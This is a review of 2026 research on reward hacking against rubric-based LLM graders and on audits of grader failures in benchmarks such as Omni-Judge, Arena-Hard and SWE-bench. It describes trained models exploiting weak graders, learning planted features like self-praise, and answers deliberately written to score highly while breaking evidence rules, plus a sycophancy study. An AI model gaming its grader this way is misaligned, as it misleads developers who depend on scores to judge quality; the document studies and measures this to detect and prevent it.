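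In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of training a model against scalar reward models, which are graders that output only a number. As training continued, a separate measure of quality rose, peaked and then fell, according to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). This pattern is known as over-optimization. In 2026, several groups tested whether it also happens when a prompted grader marks answers against a rubric.

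### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak and a strong grader once each on medical prompts and on science prompts, with all other training settings the same. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with their panel of three larger models on 76% to 83% of criteria, and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed on 92%.

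With the weak grader, the model's training score rose sharply, but the panel's score for the same answers rose much less and then leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 24.6% before training to 37.9% at step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7%, then stayed about the same. With the strong grader, the training score and the panel's score stayed close.

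The researchers also measured how much of what the model had just learned was false credit. They compared saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met at one checkpoint but marked it as unmet at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is then

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

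For example, suppose the training grader newly credits an answer for telling the user to call an ambulance (weight 5) and for naming other warning symptoms (weight 3). If the whole panel rejects only the credit for symptoms, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

| Field | Weak grader, start to end of training | Strong grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
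| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The exploitation rate rose under the weak grader and showed no upward trend under the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its rise, because random grading errors also produce newly credited criteria. Suppose a model fails 700 criteria at both checkpoints, and the grader wrongly credits a random 5% of them each time. About 33 will be newly credited by mistake. If the model has also learned to meet 100 other criteria, and the grader credits them all, the exploitation rate is 25%. If it has learned to meet only 50, the rate is 40%, so the rate can rise just because real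 progress slows.

The training score under the weak grader keeps rising while the panel's score levels off, so the model must be producing more of what the weak grader wrongly credits. Random errors don't explain the rise, because old false credits would disappear as new ones arose, adding about the same amount to the score at every checkpoint.

Under the strong grader, the two scores moved together, so much of its exploitation rate of 15% to 28% may be ordinary error. Mahmoud and colleagues instead interpret it as a smaller amount of reward hacking. They call their rates lower bounds because all three panel members must reject a credit before it counts as exploitation. But the panel may not be more accurate than the strong grader. On answers labeled by medical experts, the strong grader's macro F1 was 80.2 out of 100, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The weak grader scored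 76.3, so the panel's verdicts are better evidence against it than against the strong grader.

HealthBench provided a separate test. The table shows the medical models' scores on a fixed set of 1,000 examples.

| Training step | Trained with weak grader | Trained with strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
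| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, which doesn't match its scores.) Even at step 450, it scored well above the original model. Training with a weak grader can therefore still improve a model, but a developer who watches only the training score won't know when the model has stopped improving.

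### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs, had GPT-5.4 describe why each occurred, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds of mistake. One criterion in their data required an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (diluted blood). The invented examples below show how a grader could make each mistake on this criterion.

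- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. It might compare plasma with red cells but never mention hemodilution.
- In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state. The answer might say that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, and the grader might fill in the cause itself.
- In 29.4%, the grader accepted a related but different claim. The answer might say only that a pregnant woman has more blood.

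The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. The researchers conclude that the mistakes reflect a general difficulty in marking against rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model. This is plausible, but OpenAI developed both graders, and one model wrote all the descriptions of the mistakes, which might make the mistakes look more alike than they are.

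Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that graders sometimes credited even answers with no content, and that retraining the graders made this much rarer.

### A stopping signal that needs no second grader

Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal computed from the graded model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. The same model then calculated how likely each answer was with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The signal, called the self-internalization gap, is the average over all these answers of

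log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric.

If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero if training teaches the model to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric. The panel judged that even the untrained medical model met about 75% of the weighted criteria when the rubric was in the prompt. No medical checkpoint trained with the weak grader reached 40% without the rubric, so the answers written with the rubric were a good target throughout training.

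Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak graders, the gap peaked partway through training and then leveled off or fell, while the training score peaked at or near the end. Across the three model sizes in the medical runs with the weak grader, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training score. The gap was clearly better for picking a checkpoint, though the loss was small either way.

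### An accurate grader with an incomplete rubric

A grader can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits what makes that answer worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the model trained on medical prompts using the strong grader. The three panel members compared its answers to 500 prompts with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

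When they graded without the rubric, the panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete but nearly tripled their length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, probably because the rubrics mostly reward adding things. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues used another model to classify 12,956 of the criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6%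 to 42.5%, while the share of criteria they met for correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The longer answers also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed as answers met more of the inclusion criteria. The trained model apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. The extra mistakes still matter to a patient who reads the whole answer.

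The prompt for grading without a rubric may explain some of the preference for the original model. It listed conciseness as a quality to rate and told the graders to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against what the training had encouraged. The known bias of some graders toward long answers can't explain the result, because these graders preferred the shorter ones.

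On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the drop is smaller because HealthBench's rubrics penalize more faults. But those rubrics weren't used in the model's training or in the grading without a rubric, so they can't explain the smaller drop. The model's answers to HealthBench prompts had also grown less, by a factor of 1.7, which may explain it better.

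A stronger training grader reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality in medicine 2.26 points lower after training with the weak grader and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

A developer who checks the grader against human markers could miss this problem, because markers using the same rubric would credit the same answers. The log-probability signal did not reveal the problem either. It measures how closely the model follows the rubric, so it improved until the end of the strong-grader runs. Someone has to judge whole answers without the rubric to find what it leaves out.

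### Adding a known bias

In ordinary training, researchers don't know all of a grader's faults, so they can't be sure which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a fault themselves. In their setup, called CHERRL, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B marks the answer against the rubric, and another checks it for a chosen feature:

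reward = rubric mark + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 otherwise).

The researchers use the first term to measure quality. The grader that produces it has faults of its own, but they know exactly how much reward the added fault contributes.

One set of experiments trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The experiments tested four features on each dataset: particular words, a warm tone, a three-part format and praise for the answer itself. Reward hacking was taken to start at the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. This was repeated with 12 pairs of thresholds, and the most common step was used.

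The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, and the model took longest to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training spreads a feature sooner if it often appears in answers that already earn high rubric marks.

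There were only six runs, and a feature's initial frequency could matter as much as its association with good answers. GRPO can't reward a feature that none of the sampled answers contains. The researchers believe that the features were rare for tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, which may also be why no hacking appeared in either case. Longer training might still have produced hacking.

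Once hacking began, each feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps, except for format on VerInstruct. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. A more capable model might therefore exploit a feature that is hard to produce faster.

Self-praise did the most harm to the models trained on HealthBench. The original model scored 42.8 on the benchmark. Training raised this to 47.4 without an added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. The models rewarded for words and tone improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

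Some of the affected models lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard. The model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for a model trained on the same data without the bias. But on IFBench, a test of instruction following, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that Arena-Hard's grader gives higher scores to some of the same features as the biased grader. If so, a benchmark could fail to reveal reward hacking because its own grader rewards the features the model learned to exploit.

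They didn't test this hypothesis, and the results are mixed. The model that had learned self-praise on HealthBench did score lower on Arena-Hard, at 8.5 compared with 10.6 after unbiased training. But with win rates this low, differences of about two points could be chance. Some models may also not have carried the habit over to Arena-Hard's prompts.

Researchers can use CHERRL to test ways of detecting reward hacking from training records, because the start of hacking is known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, and compares early answers with late ones to find a habit that grows during training. Its estimates of when hacking started were within 16 steps of the measured start in five runs and 82 steps late in the format run, where the change was gradual. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed three of the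 six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Changing which criteria count

When a criterion is fixed, a model habit that satisfies it earns reward at every training step. Rubric Dropout, a method by Yang and colleagues, makes that reward less dependable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. The grader scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with one another.

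Suppose two answers each lead the rest of their group by 4 points. Answer A's lead comes from one criterion with a weight of 4, and answer B's comes from four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points before GRPO rescales the rewards. But A's lead is either 4 or 0, with a variance of 4, while B's is usually between those extremes, with a variance of 1. The reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion therefore varies more than the reward for an answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

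In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. Claude was too expensive to grade every training answer because it cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

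Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' result with different models and a different reference grader, though both studies used RubricHub and GPT-4o-mini in training. A constant difference in strictness would not explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. The fall could still be misleading if Claude became stricter as the style of the answers changed.

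The next table gives Claude's scores. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and field | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
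| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline in most cases, by as much as 7 points for the 8B science model. But in every row, the best checkpoint without dropout scored higher than the late average with it. A team that can use a stronger grader for occasional checks would gain more from stopping at the right time than from dropout, at least in these experiments. Dropout seems more useful as protection against stopping too late.

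The gains in medicine are also uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with 50% dropout. One run had a late average of 26.2, the figure in the table, but the other had 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The 3-point gain could therefore be variation between runs. The science results for the 8B model are stronger, and the difference persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

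Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the habit goes unrewarded only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and dropped each group together, so the habit goes unrewarded 50% of the time. They report better scores from Claude late in training at all three model sizes in both fields. But for the 4B medical model, they compared the grouped version's score of 25.9 with the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. The stronger one scored 26.2, slightly higher than both runs with grouped criteria.

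### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

Dropout doesn't add a missing criterion or correct a bad one. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics written by language models have these faults, using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asks for the probability, to one decimal place, that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The evidence includes no prevention trials, so the honest answer is that no probability can be given. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit for 0.0%, as if a lack of trials showed that the drug never works. Under that rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

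For each question, one model wrote a rubric from the question and evidence. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answer. Opus 5 also checked the answer against the question's certificate, a list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't permit. A rubric counted as exploited if the answer broke the certificate's rules but scored at least as high as a prepared honest answer.

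On 150 questions, exploitation rates for the 11 rubric writers ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5 also wrote and checked the attacks, so comparing it with the other writers may not be fair. On 45 questions selected because at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on these questions. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the certificates also defined what counted as a violation.

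Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation somewhat. On the same 45 questions, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for testing three models.

Qin and colleagues didn't train any models. Opus 5 could read the rubric before it wrote its answer, whereas a model in training usually has to discover by trial and error what earns a reward. The study therefore shows that these rubrics can reward unsupported answers, but not how often training would lead a model to find such answers.

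Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use similar attacks to repair rubrics before training starts. In one example, the rubric requires only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. One model looks for a bad answer like this, and another revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. They report that the repaired rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings. Both models are built on the same underlying model, so faults it can't recognize may remain.

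### Models as referees

The measured amount of reward hacking can depend heavily on which model decides what counts as hacking. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Opus 5, attacks by GPT-5.5 and the marks those attacks had received, and changed only the model that checked for violations. With the same certificates, the exploitation rate was 33.3% when Opus 5 was the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two checkers flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged. GPT-5.6-sol may have been too strict, since it rejected three of the 45 prepared honest answers, but Gemini rejected none.

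The training experiments also use models to judge their results. Mahmoud and colleagues' finding about incomplete rubrics doesn't depend on a single grader, because each of the three models on the panel preferred the original model on at least 68% of prompts when grading without the rubric. But models from different companies can share mistakes, and the expert labels used to check the panel were for answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not answers by the trained models. The Rubric Dropout experiments used only one reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

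The trained models were also small. The largest had 32 billion parameters and most had 8 billion or fewer, so the timing and size of these effects may differ in frontier models. A more capable model might learn more from the same rubric, or it might find answers that mislead the referee as well as the training grader. Both scores would then rise, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

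## Failures and checks recorded in practice

Researchers sometimes check how well a published benchmark's grader worked. These audits examine the answers, prompts and software that people used, so they can find faults that nobody thought to introduce in an experiment. One of the most detailed audits concerns Omni-MATH, a benchmark whose developers trained a grader on another grader's marks.

### A grader trained to imitate GPT-4o

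For *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) collected 4,428 mathematics competition problems, each with a reference answer. A correct answer can take many forms, so they had GPT-4o decide whether each model's answer matched the reference. They also released a cheaper, downloadable grader, Omni-Judge. They trained it on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's judgments and tested it on about 2,200 more from different problems. It agreed with GPT-4o on over 90% of the test judgments.

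That agreement measures how well Omni-Judge imitates GPT-4o, including its mistakes. As a further check, Gao and colleagues had graduate and doctoral students mark 100 answers. GPT-4o gave the same mark as the students on 98% of them and Omni-Judge on 86%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 93% to 99% for GPT-4o and 78% to 91% for Omni-Judge.

The 15 models in the original paper had an average accuracy of 30%. If the 100 answers had the same mix, a grader that marked every answer wrong would have agreed with the students about 70% of the time. On answers like these, a grader mostly has to reject wrong ones. By 2026, leading models were solving 80% to 90% of the problems, so graders mostly had to recognize correct answers, and the 2024 checks are weaker evidence of how well they do that.

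### Two mathematicians check the disagreements

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) first corrected the benchmark. A mathematician read every problem and edited 647. They excluded another 247 that were unsuitable for this kind of grading, such as those that asked for a proof or referred to a missing picture. Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each graded all the answers.

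| Graded model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini led by 3 points when GPT-5 mini graded the answers, but trailed Kimi by 3.6 points when Omni-Judge did. The graders differed most on difficult problems. On the hardest quarter, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi 3.9 points higher.

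To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in about 86 cases and GPT-5 mini in about 12. In 14 of the 100, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. With those left out, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of cases, which fits 81 out of 84.

Omni-Judge usually failed to work out whether two answers were equivalent. In one problem about the height of a cone, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6. GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

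The 96.4% covers only answers on which the graders disagreed, so it is not Omni-Judge's error rate. The graders agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge made about 290 mistakes that GPT-5 mini avoided (7% of all the answers), and GPT-5 mini made about 40 that Omni-Judge avoided (1%). The audit didn't cover any mistakes that both graders made, which would add to both figures.

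Omni-Judge may therefore be about as accurate as it was in 2024. However, an error rate of 7% is larger than the gap between any two adjacent models in GPT-5 mini's ranking. Ballon and colleagues conclude that Omni-Judge can't differentiate between models' abilities. This goes a little too far, since both graders put DeepSeek and Claude in the bottom two places, but Omni-Judge clearly can't be trusted to rank the top three.

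Errors can cancel out in a total score, as GPT-5's results show. The two graders' totals for GPT-5 differed by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers. But they disagreed on 338 answers, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 have the same developer, so GPT-5 mini may favor GPT-5's answers. Such a preference probably doesn't explain the new ranking, because switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini raised Gemini's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by only 1.1. A larger gap in the audit is that the mathematicians checked only disagreements about GPT-5's answers. Nobody has established why Omni-Judge gave Gemini such a low score. One possibility is that the 4,096-token limit Ballon and colleagues set for Omni-Judge cut off long answers.

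### Mistakes that a better grader repeats

Nine of GPT-5 mini's 12 mistakes came from errors in the dataset. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many. For example, (9, 2) works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 found all the pairs. GPT-5 mini, whose prompt told it to treat the reference as correct, marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but its explanation falsely claimed that the answer matched the reference.

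Both graders also failed on the problems that the mathematician had set aside. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a picture, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. In another problem, contestants had to estimate a number and earned more points for closer estimates. GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's rule, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because it didn't equal the exact value.

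Neither a vote between the two graders nor a check of only their disagreements would have caught these cases. Ballon and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark score as a property of the dataset, the model and the grader together, and encourage people to read through their own data.

The choice of grader can also matter very little. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used pairwise grading to predict the performance of 16 newer models, repeating the analysis with three strong graders. Changing the grader shifted the squared prediction error on a task by a median of 0.30, compared with a median gap of 0.78 between pairwise grading and absolute scoring. All three graders were among the strongest models of the previous six months, so this is evidence about swapping one strong grader for another, not about graders as different as Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini.

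### Verdicts that the criteria don't explain

Arena-Hard has no answer key, so an auditor can't count wrong marks as the mathematicians did. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested something else: whether a grader's overall verdict follows from its marks on the criteria in its prompt. For each pair of answers, the grader compared them on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted the equation

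overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + remainder,

where the b's are weights estimated from the data. They also fitted a more flexible version that included squares and products of the marks. The table gives the share of the variation in overall verdicts that remained unexplained. Where there are two figures, they come from grading different sets of models.

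| Grader | Reasoning | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Off | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Off | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B | On | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Off | 60.0%, 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | On | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Off | 87.4%, 90.5% |

The paper gives the average as about 55%, though these eight values average 61.5%.

An unexplained share of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the verdicts are wrong, because the prompt also asked the grader to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question. A careful grader might judge a coding question mainly on correctness and a poem mainly on style, and a single set of weights can't fit both. But changing weights seem unlikely to account for an unexplained share of 90%, and a developer who reads DeepSeek's marks on the criteria would learn little about why it preferred one answer. A low unexplained share doesn't prove that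 a grader is accurate, since it could misjudge every criterion and then derive its verdict perfectly from those marks.

The graders also barely distinguished between the criteria. For most pairs, the marks had a rank correlation above 0.93. Some correlation is natural, because a stronger model may write answers that are both more accurate and more complete. But style and correctness are different enough that such a high correlation suggests both marks reflect a general impression of the answer.

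Arena-Hard converts verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. After this conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty and makes the ranking look more reliable than it is.

This criticism is only partly convincing. If the unexplained part of each verdict were random, it would mostly average out over 500 prompts and the ranking could still be right, but averaging would not remove a preference for markdown. The audit doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

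### A check on reasoning that misses planted errors

Some metrics rely on a grader to check the working as well as the final answer. CoT-Pass@k, a metric for mathematics, counts a solution as correct only if its answer and its chain of thought are both right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the grader that the metric specifies, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, along with two other models, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. It planted errors in 720 solutions to problems from five benchmarks.

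When the error was a wrong number in an intermediate step, each grader's acceptance rate stayed within four percentage points of its rate for the unaltered solutions. A wrong final answer lowered the rate by 47 to 98 points for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, but by only 15 to 27 points for the specified grader, which still accepted 71% of these solutions.

The missed steps matter more than the 71%, because the metric already requires a correct final answer and depends on the grader to catch faulty reasoning that still reaches one. None of the three graders did this reliably. They might do better on other errors, since one altered number may look more like a typing mistake than a gap in an argument. Anyone could still have run this test before adopting the metric, because it needs no human labels beyond the location of the planted error.

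### Faults in the software and the scale

Software can record a grader's correct verdict wrongly. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports such a case from a study of whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. In a pilot run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the software recorded 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT, which would mean that the model had answered every trivia question correctly at its first attempt.

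The researchers knew that a count of zero incorrect answers was impossible because they had already read transcripts with wrong answers in them. Their software searched each verdict for the word CORRECT before searching for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the software recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They fixed the search and regraded the transcripts, which took minutes because they had saved the model's answers. They now recommend checking for impossible values, such as a count of zero for an outcome known to exist, before trusting any grades.

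Missing verdicts can distort a score less visibly. In the Arena-Hard audit, verdicts that the software couldn't extract were counted as "no preference", so a grader that often failed to give a readable verdict on one model's answers would pull that model's score toward a tie. Inspect leaves such cases out.

A poorly chosen scale can also make graders disagree with human markers. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared graders with a human marker on 1,000 cases, and counted a proof as passed only if all three grader marks were passes. This rule gave a different result from the human marker on 121 cases, passing 45 that the human had failed and failing 76 that the human had passed.

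In 32 of those 45 wrong passes, the human mark was 4 or 5. The graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 counted as a pass. A grader that found a proof largely right but incomplete therefore had to either give it a mark that was much too low or pass it. Adding the missing marks to the scale might remove many of these errors without changing the model.

The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, mark 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks. It agreed with the human marker on 22 and with the graders on 18. This split suggests that many of the disputed proofs were hard to mark, so counting all 121 as clear grader errors would probably be unfair. The researchers acknowledge, though, that a third opinion from a model doesn't show that the human was wrong.

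### Programs fail too

Test programs and string matching also make errors. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs real software and test programs check whether the repair works. OpenAI audited 138 hard problems in this benchmark and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken.

The 59.4% figure shouldn't be applied to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI examined hard problems. A problem with a broken test looks hard even if it is easy, since the test rejects correct fixes. Flawed tests are therefore more common among the problems that strong models fail, much as grader errors make up a larger share of recorded failures when a model's accuracy approaches 100%.

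For short answers, a grader may be better than a program. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) had two graders mark 1,770 outcomes that a strict string-matching program had already marked. gpt-oss-120b agreed with the program on 96.6% of them (kappa 0.94) and Gemma-4-31B on 95.9% (kappa 0.93). Most of the disagreements involved answers that the program couldn't read, for instance because the model had put its answer in bold. On the 1,515 outcomes that the program could read, both graders agreed with it 98.2% of the time.

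The graders were also right in many of the remaining disagreements, because the answer was correct but contained extra words or took another form. In a few cases, a grader accepted a paraphrase that a strict reader might reject. No humans marked the answers, so the comparison would miss any answer that the program and both graders misjudged. That risk is probably small when the task is to find a known name in a short reply.

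A program has one practical advantage in that its mistakes are repeatable and a developer can trace them to a rule. Once they know that bold type causes failures, a small change fixes all of them. A developer who finds that Omni-Judge can't simplify fractions can reword the prompt, but has to measure the result again to know whether it helped.

### Ratings of a company's own research

Companies also use graders to describe their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. There is no answer key to check these ratings against. The grader is also from the same model family as the Claude model whose contribution it rates, so self-preference could push the index up.

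Disclosing the grader warns readers about this risk but doesn't measure it. People who worked on the projects could measure it by rating a sample without seeing the model's ratings. They might overrate their own contributions, so the sample should include projects that outside researchers can judge from the records.

The trend in such an index would be more reliable than its level if one grader applied the same criteria to every month, because a constant bias would affect all the months. But Claude changes between months. If newer versions describe their work more fully or confidently in the records, the ratings could rise even when the division of labor stays the same.

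### What guidance asks for

In February 2026, RAND, a nonprofit research institution, released the Judge Reliability Harness, free software that generates and runs tests for any combination of grader and rubric. Dev and colleagues argue that evaluators need more reliable graders rather than more complex ones, and cite studies in which a simple rubric-based grader did at least as well as more elaborate methods.

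In guidance from October 2026, Google asks teams to check graders in three ways, according to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026). The first is to grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. The second is to compare the grader with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The third is to use more than one grader, either by giving each a single criterion or by running at least two models on the same output and comparing the results.

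Correcting for chance helps avoid overrating lenient graders. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a center for educational technology at the National University of Singapore, found such leniency in 14 models that checked feedback. They recognized valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a grader with rates of exactly 96% and 25% will be right 89% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, will be only 0.25.

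Another Google document, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, tells web developers to revise a grader's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human ones, and then to test it on new inputs. The final test matters because repeated revisions may fit the prompt only to the answers used to revise it.

Repeated runs and swapped answers need only computer time, so most of the work is human marking. Marking 200 answers takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each, or 200 hours if they are proofs that take an hour each. AICET used about 200 person-hours of human annotation to build a correction that reduced the largest error in its estimates to 1.2%.

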